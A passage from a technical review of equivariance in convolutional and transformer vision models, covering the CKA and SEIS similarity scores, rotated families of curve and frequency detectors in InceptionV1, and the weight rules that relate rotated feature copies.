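The low floor for rotated pixels has a less welcome explanation as well. Interpolation does destroy information, and CKA barely changes when it does. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated this with an equivariant layer whose correct $M_g$ they knew, so that they could compute its true error. They rotated 256 digits by 114.6 degrees and then coarsened the layer's output grid, with and without blurring it first:

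| Rotation and output grid | True error | CKA | CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, full grid | 0.000 | 1.0000 | 0.073 |
| 114.6°, full grid | 0.134 | 0.9994 | 0.072 |
| 114.6°, coarsened | 0.217 | 0.9995 | 0.073 |
| 114.6°, blurred, then coarsened | 0.153 | 0.9989 | 0.043 |

Coarsening without a blur increased the true error by 62%, and blurring removed most of the increase. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout and was marginally highest where the error was greatest. The shuffled scores show that CKA was not high for every input. Schlesinger and colleagues explain that interpolation changes every feature slightly but leaves the similarities between images almost unchanged.

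A CKA near 1 is therefore poor evidence that a layer keeps position precisely.

### Rotated training data in six kinds of task

Schlesinger and colleagues used CKA to test whether training on rotated data makes ordinary networks more equivariant. The tasks were recognising images, colouring greyscale photographs, predicting fluid flow and predicting stress in a material. The last two tasks used data both on grids and on sets of points. For grids, they trained convolutional networks, U-Nets (which copy detail from early layers to late ones), vision transformers and perceptrons, though not every type on every task. They ran each combination of data and network ten times.

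On most tasks, rotated training data increased the CKA of the final layer. The exception was colorization, and the paper attributes this to colorization relying more on texture than on position. The output of a colorization network may also rotate with its input fairly well without special training, because a grey photograph already contains the outlines and shading of the coloured one.

The image recognition result concerns only the final layer, so it does not contradict the small effects that Kvinge and colleagues and Bruintjes and colleagues found in inner layers. Schlesinger and colleagues argue that departures from orthogonality should largely cancel in a comparison between two networks of the same design. But rotated data might itself make the maps more nearly orthogonal, which would raise CKA even if the features were no more equivariant. For a classifier, a higher final-layer score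 may also mean greater invariance, which CKA cannot distinguish from equivariance that preserves pose.

### SEIS: separate scores for equivariance and invariance

Lin and colleagues designed SEIS (short for subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores) to make that distinction. It compares the ways in which activity varies across grid positions. For $b$ images and a layer with $c$ channels on an $h\times w$ grid, the procedure is:

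1. Arrange the features in a matrix with one row for each of the $hw$ grid positions and one column for each combination of image and channel.
2. Build a second matrix in the same way from the transformed images.
3. In each matrix, keep the main patterns across positions, enough to account for 99% of the variance, and discard the rest.
4. Find a weighted sum of patterns in the first matrix and one in the second that correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. Repeat for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is canonical correlation analysis.

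The equivariance score is the average of these correlations, $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_r$. If the content of the left edge moves to the top, weights on the left edge of the first grid will match weights on the top edge of the second, and the correlation is high even though the content has moved. The invariance score also requires the two sets of weights, $w_i$ and $v_i$, to be aligned:

$$S_{\text{inv}}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r\rho_i\,\frac{|\langle w_i,v_i\rangle|}{\|w_i\|\,\|v_i\|}.$$

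In the example, the correlation is high but the weights are at different positions, so this score is low. SEIS therefore measures invariance in the strict sense, while Bruintjes and colleagues use the weaker sense.

To validate the scores, Lin and colleagues directly shifted, scaled or rotated the feature grids that one convolutional layer produced for handwritten digits. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85, while the invariance score dropped sharply. Unchanged features scored close to 1 on both, and random features scored close to 0.

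### Channels that exchange values

This check transformed the feature grids instead of the images, so no channel had to exchange values with another. Schlesinger and colleagues tested the case where channels do exchange values and found that SEIS fails. SEIS correctly classified a steerable network's features as rearranged when they only rotated the grid, but the equivariance score dropped as if the information had been destroyed when they applied the true channel part of the network's map.

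This happens because SEIS compares each column of the first matrix with the column for the same image and channel in the second. For the Sobel pair, a quarter turn moves the second channel's values, with their sign reversed, into the first channel. The first channel's original column is then compared with values that came from the second channel, and no weighting of positions can correct that. SEIS therefore needs no rule for where positions go, but it does assume that channels stay the same.

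The objection matters less for Lin and colleagues' results, because they used small transformations, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image and scalings between 0.9 and 1.1. In the Sobel pair, a 15-degree rotation mixes the channels only slightly, so that each keeps 97% of its own value and takes on 26% of the other's. A channel that responds only to a narrow range of angles would change more. The scores therefore measure how layers respond to small rotations, and a layer could score very differently on quarter turns.

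### SEIS scores by depth

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), equivariance fell from about 0.95 in the early layers to about 0.45 in the deepest, while invariance rose from 0.11 to roughly 0.3. Both settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. Training on randomly warped images raised the deepest layer's equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and its invariance from 0.28 to 0.41, so neither increased at the expense of the other.

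Part of the rise in invariance may come from the coarser grid. A 5% shift is 1.6 pixels in a photograph 32 pixels wide, but a fifth of a position on a 4 by 4 grid, a common size for the last stage of such a network. The features therefore barely move, even in a layer that preserves position as well as its grid allows.

Lin and colleagues also scored networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Equivariance, first layer | Equivariance, last layer | Invariance, last layers |
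|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36 | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |

The transformer's equivariance peaked at about 0.59 in the middle layers. It started low, which is unsurprising because a 5% shift of a 224-pixel image is about 11 pixels, less than one 16-pixel patch. When Lin and colleagues removed, shuffled or randomised the position labels that the transformer adds to its patches, its average equivariance fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. They did not retrain the network, so part of the drop may reflect general damage from unfamiliar inputs.

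Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, have to restore the detail that their early layers discard. Their first half, the encoder, followed the same trend as the classifiers. The trend in the second half, the decoder, depended on its design. In a U-Net, equivariance fell at first and then recovered strongly in the later layers. Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery to the connections that copy high-resolution features from the encoder. In a simpler decoder without these connections, equivariance kept falling, so the recovery that their abstract reports for segmentation decoders in general seems to depend on them.

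The scores also depended on the training task. At the narrowest point between encoder and decoder, a network trained both to classify and to segment images had the highest scores for equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22). A network trained only to classify had the lowest scores for both. Lin and colleagues think the classifier scored lowest because it averages over all positions at the end, so training does not penalise it for putting features in the wrong place.

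## Rotated copies of one feature in trained vision models

CKA and SEIS summarize a whole layer in one or two numbers, so they cannot show how individual channels respond when an image rotates. Researchers at OpenAI examined individual channels in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and found families of channels that detect the same pattern at different orientations. When the image rotates, a different channel in the family responds, so the active channel can indicate the pattern's orientation.

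Researchers in this area usually call a channel a neuron. A channel applies the same weights at every grid position, so they can study it at one position and largely ignore the others.

### Ten curve detectors

The best-studied family consists of ten neurons that respond to curved edges. They are in a layer called mixed3b, the last of the five that the team classed as early vision. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of these curves as about 60 pixels. One neuron might respond most to an arch, another to a bowl, and others to curves at angles in between.

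In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues match this family to the formal definition. At each point in the image, the ten responses form a vector. Rotating the image about that point by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, moves each response to the next neuron in the family. The channel part of $M_g$ is therefore a cyclic permutation, and the spatial part moves the grid positions as usual. The four rectified Sobel filters behave the same way under quarter turns.

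Two conditions have to hold for this to be exact. Suppose neuron $i$ prefers curves at angle $\theta_i$ and responds to a curve at angle $\theta$ with strength $r(\theta-\theta_i)$. After the image turns by $\alpha$, its response is

$$r(\theta+\alpha-\theta_i)=r\big(\theta-(\theta_i-\alpha)\big),$$

which is what a neuron preferring the angle $\theta_i-\alpha$ gave before the turn. The responses change places exactly if such a neuron exists for every $i$, which requires suitably spaced preferences, and if all the neurons share the same function $r$. Plotted against the angle, $r$ is the neuron's tuning curve.

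### Rotating photographs that excite one detector

Researchers took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. Each neuron's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation. As one neuron stopped responding, the next one started, and together they covered all orientations.

The fall in the first neuron's response is weak evidence by itself. The team had picked the photographs because that neuron responded to them, so almost any change would lower its response. The rise in its neighbours' responses is more convincing, because the team did not choose the photographs to excite those neurons.

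Each detector responds to a fairly broad range of orientations. In photographs, detector 379's highest values before the rectifier came from curves close to its preferred orientation. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without curves, but also from some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves rotated further than that. The neuron therefore responds over a range of roughly 90 degrees. Ten detectors are 36 degrees apart on average, so a typical curve should activate two or three of them.

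This overlap matters for rotations that are not multiples of 36 degrees. As a rough model, let the response fall in a straight line from 1 at the preferred angle to 0 at 45 degrees away, and take four neighbouring detectors that prefer −36, 0, 36 and 72 degrees:

| Angle of the curve | −36° | 0° | 36° | 72° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 18° | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 36° | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

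Turning the curve by 36 degrees moves every value one place along. Turning it by 18 degrees gives values that are not a reordering of the first row. The orientation can still be recovered from them, as it can with the rectified Sobel filters under a 45-degree turn, but the permutation describes only the ten rotations that are multiples of 36 degrees.

### Drawn curves and corners

Photographs are not labelled with the orientation or radius of their curves, so the team also drew artificial curves, varied both properties and measured each neuron's response to every combination. The strongest responses were as much as 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. The curves that produced them had roughly the orientation and curvature that the team expected from images optimised to excite the neuron.

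The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They responded over a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, because the edge of a tight curve runs in more directions. A full circle contains a curve at every orientation. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, even though a straight line contains no curve. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

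Because the neurons also responded to straight edges, they might detect any edge, bent or straight, at the right orientation. A further test used corners made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line ran along the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the two lines together came closest to that curve. Rounding the corner in stages increased the peak response each time, which suggests that the neurons do prefer curves.

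In these drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. The smooth function $r$ is therefore an idealisation, and at a fine scale the neurons cannot be exact copies that differ only in angle.

### How often the neurons respond to something else

A neuron that responds perfectly to drawn curves could still respond mostly to other things in photographs. To test this for detector 379, a member of the team labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing the neuron's activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the detector's preferred orientation, and images without a curve. The sample contained equal numbers of photographs from each range of activation, so strong responses were well represented.

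The neuron's strongest responses were to curves. It was active in only about 11% of cases, and most of those activations were weak. The labels for weak activations were much more mixed. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activity when each case is weighted by the strength of the response. Some of the remainder is probably due to labelling errors, because closer inspection revealed faint curves in many photographs labelled as having none.

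This labelling covered one neuron out of ten. The case for the whole family depends on the rotated photographs and the drawings, which test rotation better because they vary the angle directly.

### Edges, lines and changes in texture

The team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into groups, and many of the groups are families of rotated copies. These examples show how the pattern affects the range of angles a family has to cover:

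| Family | Layer | Pattern repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, with either side dark | second | 180° |
| Lines (about a quarter of the layer) | third | 180° |
| Hatch textures | third | 90° |
| High-low frequency detectors (15 neurons) | fourth | 360° |
| Curves (10 neurons) | fifth | 360° |

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred content on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) tests them with artificial images that have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 neurons covered the full circle. They also responded to changes of texture within an object, such as an MP3 player's brushed metal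 next to its shiny screen, so they do not detect only the outlines of objects.

The same five layers contain several other rotation families. In mixed3b, Olah and colleagues list detectors for object boundaries, sharp curves that stick out (which they call divots) and fur that parts in a particular direction. Features can also vary in hue or scale. For example, circle detectors respond to small circles in early layers and larger ones in later layers.

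Some neurons detect one colour next to its opposite. Moving both colours halfway around the colour wheel swaps them, which has the same effect as rotating the image by 180 degrees. A family of these neurons that covers every orientation therefore needs only half of the hues.

### Why some families repeat after a half or quarter turn

A line looks the same after a half turn, so a line detector's tuning curve repeats every 180 degrees, and a family of line detectors needs to cover only half the circle. A hatch texture consists of two sets of stripes that cross at right angles. A quarter turn moves each set onto the other, so a hatch detector's tuning curve repeats every 90 degrees.

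The rotation period of an edge detector depends on whether it distinguishes the bright side of an edge from the dark side. The horizontal Sobel filter responds differently to an edge that is bright on the right and one that is bright on the left, so its response repeats only after a full turn. Many edge detectors in InceptionV1's second layer respond equally to both, so their period is 180 degrees. High-low frequency detectors distinguish the high-frequency side from the low-frequency side, but the boundary detectors in the next layer mostly do not.

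Because of these symmetries, tests that use only quarter turns can miss a feature's sensitivity to orientation. A hatch detector's response is the same after each quarter turn, so it passes as invariant in the weaker sense, but turning the image by 45 degrees would change its response. Lenc and Vedaldi used quarter turns to count invariant channels in AlexNet, and Bruintjes and colleagues used them for their rotation scores, so a hatch detector would have counted as invariant under both methods. Some of the channels they counted as invariant to rotation may therefore be tuned to orientation.

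Tests on handwritten digits also show how a symmetry in the images affects the features. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) used a plain three-layer convolutional network to classify digits at the four orientations in C4. It averaged the features separately for each orientation and measured how much of the total variance the differences between the four averages explained. This share rose from 0.6% in the first layer to 8.8% in the last. Of the variance tied to rotation, 97% to 99% came from differences that repeat every 180 degrees, because a pen stroke looks nearly the same after a half turn.

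These figures are averages over many digits. If a neuron responded in one direction for some digits and in the opposite direction for others, its responses could cancel out. The result therefore does not rule out neurons that distinguish a digit from its upside-down copy.

InceptionV1 seems to distinguish curves from their opposites gradually, over several layers. It contains curve detectors in four consecutive layers, starting with the third. In the third and fourth layers, each detector responds strongly to curves near one orientation and weakly to curves near the opposite one, so a detector for arches also responds weakly to bowls. The ten detectors in mixed3b, the next layer, lack this weaker response.

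### Mirrored pairs in the middle layers

Olah and colleagues find that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers, while left-right mirrored pairs of features become common. Their examples include detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, S-shaped curves and their mirror images, and a person standing to the left or right of an animal.

This is probably because an edge or a small curve can occur at any angle in an upright scene, while a dog usually has its feet on the ground and may face either way. The curve detectors in the layer after mixed3b fit this explanation. One of them seems to respond to upward curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A rotated copy of this detector would respond to a cup on its side, which is much rarer in photographs.

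The dog detectors also show how a network can combine mirrored features into an invariant one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced two pathways through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and the other for heads facing right. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to both, and these neurons discard the direction that the separate pathways keep.

The decline of rotated copies with depth is consistent with the fitted maps for AlexNet, which corrected quarter turns less well in deeper layers. Those maps use every channel, while the catalogue of families identifies what particular channels detect. However, the researchers did not count the families in each layer, so the catalogue's description of the decline is based on their impressions.

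### Gaps in the families

The researchers assembled these families by hand, mainly by looking at what excited each neuron and how it connected to others. The groups vary in quality. The researchers studied the curve detectors for months but gave many other neurons only a few minutes, and they describe some groups as categories of convenience. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Selection bias is therefore a serious concern deeper in the network, where researchers looking for recognisable families could easily miss neurons that don't fit such a pattern.

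Even the curve family is incomplete, because its tuning curves leave two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. If a curve rotates into a gap, all ten neurons may respond weakly, whereas a permutation would require one of them to respond strongly. The family therefore does not satisfy the definition exactly, even for rotations by 36 degrees. The layer as a whole may do better, because other neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used combinations of neurons to recover features for several of the missing orientations.

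Olah and colleagues warn that a neuron may differ from the rest of its family in some of its connections or respond to an extra pattern. Treating all the members as exact copies would hide these differences, but a method that requires every channel to match perfectly could reject a family because of small irregularities.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are harder to assign to a family of rotated copies. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no visual property that these share. Such neurons also occur in early layers. Gorton examined one in the second layer, unclassified in the earlier catalogue, and found that it combined brightness gradients at several orientations with colour contrasts and edge-like patterns. When the image is rotated, the response of such a neuron could be split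 among several neurons. No single neuron would then be its rotated copy, although a linear map that mixes channels might still match its response.

### Evidence from other convolutional networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They report finding curve detectors in every substantial vision model they had examined carefully, but say they have only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks.

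The later paper *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports families of these detectors whose orientations cover the full circle in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four networks, the detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. For an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, however, the paper gives only three candidates, which vary in orientation but do not form a complete family. One detects fine detail to the left or right, and two detect it above or below.

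Evidence for curve-sensitive neurons also comes from outside the OpenAI team. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested single neurons of an image classifier the way neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex. They found many that are selective for the curvature of a shape's boundary and keep this preference when the shape moves. However, such neurons form a rotation family only if they prefer the same curve at different angles.

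Kvinge and colleagues did not find rotated copies when they compared filters in ordinary AlexNets trained on handwritten digits. This does not necessarily contradict the families in the AlexNet trained on photographs, because Kvinge and colleagues looked for matching weights, whereas the OpenAI team compared what whole neurons respond to. Two neurons can respond to similar patterns without having identical weights. Digits also vary far less than photographs and may not require the same features.

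As a different check, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, but training determined which patterns they detected. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. This confirmed a useful prediction, although the researchers matched the features by eye and the network, which they had not tuned, classified photographs very poorly.

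Mirrored copies can appear well before the middle layers if the task requires them. Shahverdi and colleagues trained tanh networks to follow left-right mirroring and found that the first layer contained symmetric filters and filters with a mirrored partner, sometimes with the opposite sign. The sign does not matter because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, so the next layer can reverse it. The networks were not trained to follow up-down mirroring but still did to some extent, though less closely than left-right mirroring.

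### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

Vision transformers can develop similar families, although their individual neurons are more likely to mix unrelated patterns. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore used sparse autoencoders to separate each layer's activations into features, and people labelled about 6,600 of these features across three models. The researchers found several curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer trained on labelled images. When they rotated a curve, as the OpenAI team had done, each detector responded consistently to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles.

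This extends the finding to a network without convolutions after its first step. However, the curve detectors in this family are directions that the autoencoder learned, so a comparison of single neurons could miss the family. Position may also affect their responses. Another early feature in the same study detects L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the grid of patches, and does not respond when a corner is split between patches. If the curve detectors share this limitation, rotating a photograph about its centre could change their responses simply because the curve falls differently across the patches.

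### One continuous range of curves

The number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 may have no special significance. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the network in *Structuring Sparsity*, using a method that looks for small groups of directions instead of single directions, so that a feature can vary continuously within its group. They conclude that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous set of activations, in which nearby points represent similar curves.

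On this view, each neuron's tuning curve shows how strongly it responds at different points in the same set. This would explain why the detectors overlap and why the layer can still represent the angles between them when they are unevenly spaced. It also allows for rotations that aren't multiples of 36 degrees. Turning a curve in the image by 18 degrees moves the activation to another point in the set, though no permutation of the ten neurons describes that move.

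## How the weights between rotated copies are arranged

A neuron's response depends on its incoming weights, so the weights should show how a family covers many angles. The simplest arrangement would be a single weight pattern repeated at each angle, and Olah and colleagues found roughly this in InceptionV1. They call a set of features and the weights connecting them a circuit.

### The weight rule

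Let $T$ be the operation that replaces each feature with its rotated copy. For a counterclockwise quarter turn, $T$ takes a detector for arches to a detector for curves shaped like an opening bracket. A detector for a pattern that looks the same after the turn, such as a circle, is its own copy. If $W_{a\to b}$ is the weight from feature $a$ in one layer to feature $b$ in the next, the rule is

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

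In a convolutional layer, each of these weights is really a small filter. Write $K_{a\to b}(u)$ for the weight that $b$ gives to $a$ at a distance and direction $u$ from its own position, and $R$ for the rotation of the grid. The full rule is then

$$K_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Ru)=K_{a\to b}(u).$$

For example, if the arch detector gives a weight of 0.5 to earlier arch detectors one position above it, the bracket detector must give a weight of 0.5 to earlier bracket detectors one position to its left.

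To see why this makes the next layer equivariant, suppose the earlier layer already is. Rotating the image then moves the value $F_a(p)$ to feature $T(a)$ at position $Rp$, so $F'_{T(a)}(Rp)=F_a(p)$. Feature $T(b)$ at position $Rp$ now receives

$$\sum_{a,u}K_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Ru)\,F'_{T(a)}(Rp+Ru)=\sum_{a,u}K_{a\to b}(u)\,F_a(p+u),$$

which is what $b$ received at $p$ before the turn. (The constants that the layer adds must also be equal for all the copies.)

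The filter has to rotate with the features. If the bracket detector used the arch detector's filter, it would add up bracket-shaped pieces placed along an arch. Each piece would run across the curve instead of along it, as in the burst of rays from the first section.

### A worked example with four curve detectors

Olah and colleagues illustrate the rule with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart and their connections to four in a later layer. Each later detector receives positive weights from the earlier detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. Leaving out the spatial pattern and choosing simple numbers, the weights could be

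$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&1&0&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0&1&0\\0&-\tfrac12&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad
P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The features are in the order arch, opening bracket, bowl, closing bracket, and $P$ moves each value to the next place, as a counterclockwise quarter turn does. Multiplying in either order gives the same matrix:

$$WP=PW=\begin{bmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0&1\\1&0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&1&0&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

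Rotating first and then applying the weights is therefore the same as applying the weights first and then rotating. Here is what happens to an image that contains a slightly tilted arch:

| Image | Earlier detectors | Weighted sums | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As taken | 1, 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.85, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.85, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| After a quarter turn | 0, 1, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.85, 0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0.85, 0.2, 0 |

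In every column, the second row is the first row shifted by one place. The rectifier preserves this shift because it acts on each value separately, so reordering the values before or after it gives the same result.

The negative weights also remove the earlier bowl detector's weak response of 0.3. This may be why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the earlier detectors' weak response to opposite curves.

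A small error in one weight breaks the equivariance slightly. Reducing the bracket detector's weight on its own orientation from 1 to 0.8 would lower its response to the turned image from 0.85 to 0.65, while the arch detector's response to the original would stay at 0.85.

### The same weights by design

Convolution already imposes this rule for shifts, where $T$ moves a feature to another position. Olah and colleagues note that fully connected networks trained on images learn the same edge filters at many positions. A convolutional network stores each filter once, but its first layer still learns copies that differ in rotation, scale and colour.

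Group-equivariant networks, such as those of Cohen and Welling, extend the idea to rotations. An ordinary layer needs 16 separate filters to connect four rotated copies to four others, but a group-equivariant layer needs only four, one for each relative angle, and rotates these to produce the rest. With 16 rotations, an ordinary layer needs 256 filters and a group-equivariant layer needs 16. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) introduces layers that share weights in this way and can make a network partly or fully equivariant to rotation.

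An ordinary network has no constraint that keeps the copies equal, and some may be missing. If the curve family has a gap where $T(b)$ should be, the rule cannot be applied there, although Gorton recovered some of the missing orientations from combinations of neurons. Because the weights lie on a square grid, a 5 by 5 filter can be rotated exactly by 90 degrees but not by 36, so ten evenly spaced detectors could not all have filters that are exact rotated copies of each other, even if training favoured exact copies.

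*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) describes a looser form of the rule that may suit ordinary networks better. It models each neuron's weights as a random draw from a distribution and requires only the distribution to be symmetric. Gaussian weights meet this requirement if their covariance matrix commutes with the rotation, as $W$ does with $P$. Individual neurons then don't need exact rotated partners, but a large layer should still treat all orientations about equally.

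It is less clear why training would produce the rule for rotation. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues derives layerwise equivariance from an equivariant output, but InceptionV1 was trained on mostly upright photographs, which did not require it to give the same label at every angle. The likelier cause is that edges and small curves occur at all angles even in upright photographs, so the same computation is useful at every angle.

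### Creating orientation from unoriented inputs

Olah and colleagues describe three cases. In the simplest, the inputs are unoriented and the outputs form a rotated family. Since $T(a)=a$ for the inputs, the rule reduces to rotating one filter. Their example is the family of 15 high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred content on the other.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines the weights of these detectors to find out whether they inherit their orientation from oriented inputs. Most of the strong inputs to one detector fall into two groups. One group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors receive input from the same two groups, but their excitatory and inhibitory sides are at different angles.

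The paper then summarises each group as a single weighted combination of neurons, using a method called non-negative matrix factorisation, and tests the two combinations on artificial textures. One responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignore orientation. The orientation must therefore come mainly from where the weights lie. The columns of weights also follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which the paper compares to the Sobel filter. If $H$ and $L$ are the maps of fine and coarse texture, a detector is roughly

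$$\text{ReLU}\big(S_x\star H-S_x\star L\big),$$

a Sobel filter that measures changes in texture instead of brightness.

InceptionV1 has a bottleneck with few channels between these layers, which could make the two combinations look neater than they are. But the paper finds similar combinations in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and notes that the result also holds in models without this bottleneck. One input neuron is an exception because it already responds to contrasts in texture. If the detectors used its orientation, its weights should form a stripe along the boundary. Instead, it seems to contribute only as another detector of fine texture.

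This kind of circuit cannot add information about pose, because each layer is computed entirely from the one before, but it does change the form of that information. Before the circuit, the direction of the boundary is implicit in how fine and coarse texture are arranged across the grid. After it, which channel is active also indicates the direction, so some of the information can survive when later layers coarsen the grid.

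The same thing happens with mirroring. In a detector for a person beside an animal, human detectors excite one side and inhibit the other, while other neurons, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. Swapping the weights on the two sides gives the mirrored detector.

### Removing orientation

A circle detector is its own rotated copy, so $T(b)=b$ and the rule becomes

$$K_{T(a)\to b}(Ru)=K_{a\to b}(u).$$

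Every curve detector contributes in the same way but from its own side, with arches above the centre and bowls below it. Many rotated inputs feed one output here, whereas in the previous arrangement one input fed many rotated outputs. Olah and colleagues find this pattern at several scales, with small curves forming a small circle detector in an early layer and large curves forming a large one in a later layer.

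Another of their examples resembles the ring and the burst of rays from the first section. Two neurons combine the same kind of early line detectors. One has positive weights where lines run at right angles to the direction from the centre, so it detects small circles. The other has positive weights where lines run along that direction, so it detects diverging lines. Neither output is oriented, but the network could not compute both if the earlier layer had discarded the orientation of the lines.

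*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) provides independent evidence about a circle detector, using a method that removes connections while preserving a neuron's response to chosen images. The detector's responses to arcs at different angles depended on separable sets of weights, whereas its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same angle depended on the same weights. As a control, the researchers randomly split the images for another neuron, which responds to both dogs and metal cylinders. Responses to the two halves depended on the same connections, so the method does not find separate circuits everywhere. The result supports the idea that circle detection combines separately detected arcs, but the researchers did not test whether the separate sets of weights are rotated copies.

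The circle detector loses the orientation of any single arc, since an arch above the centre and a bowl below it have the same effect, but it still records where the circle is. *Structure is in the zoom* measures this kind of loss in a digit classifier designed to be equivariant to quarter turns. The score for structure related to rotation falls from 0.096 in the last layer to about zero (−0.009) after the network averages over the four orientations, as the design guarantees. The score for structure related to the digits hardly changes, going from 0.041 to 0.047.

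Some circuits remove only part of the orientation. The boundary detectors that follow the high-low frequency detectors preserve the angle of the boundary but mostly ignore which side has the finer detail. Their connections from high-low frequency detectors 180 degrees apart have nearly equal weights.

### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and right in separate pathways. Olah and colleagues found in *Zoom In* that these pathways inhibit each other at every step before later neurons combine them. The network could discard the head's direction much earlier by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur.

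The combining neurons' responses also depend on position. Their positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two kinds of head, so that the snouts meet at the same point. Detectors for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Because the directions are kept separate, the network can detect whether the parts are arranged correctly before it discards the direction. Cohen and Welling make this argument for equivariance.

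Olah reports in his 2020 talk that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone because it shows that the classification depends on the pathway. However, the slides give no error rates, and *Zoom In* mentions more direct routes from parts of heads to the later detectors.

### Passing orientation on

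When both layers contain rotated families, the weights depend on the angle between the two features. The four curve detectors in InceptionV1 show this most clearly. Each connection is a 5 by 5 filter whose positive weights lie along the preferred curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later detector therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, for a shorter piece of curve running in the right direction. For an earlier detector at a slightly different angle, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the two match better. The output keeps both the position and the orientation of the curve, and it responds to orientation more cleanly than its inputs do.

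Colour can follow the same rule. Each neuron that detects one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it excites the neuron for the same hue in the next layer and tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues. Other circuits pass on the orientation of a colour contrast but not its hues. Line detectors, for example, receive positive weights from colour contrasts across the line and negative weights from contrasts along it, whatever the hues are.

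The published patterns are probably more regular than the network as a whole. Olah and colleagues chose the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. The filters shown are also products of two successive sets of weights, which leaves out the rectifier between them. The evidence consists of pictures of weights, with no measure of how closely all the connections follow the rule.

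Bökman and Kahl come closer to such a score for mirroring. They measured how much accuracy a network loses when they average it with its mirrored and reordered copy. Networks trained with random mirroring were close to networks that are equivariant by construction, and adding a penalty for changed outputs brought them very close. One could do the same with quarter turns, averaging only the early layers, where rotated families are common.

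### Curve detectors with handwritten weights

If the weight patterns explain how curve detection works, it should be possible to write the weights without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, with an artificial network that builds curve detectors step by step from edges and lines. According to Olah's talk, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. This is practical because the weights are arranged regularly, so a program can generate a whole family of curve detectors from one pattern and a list of angles.

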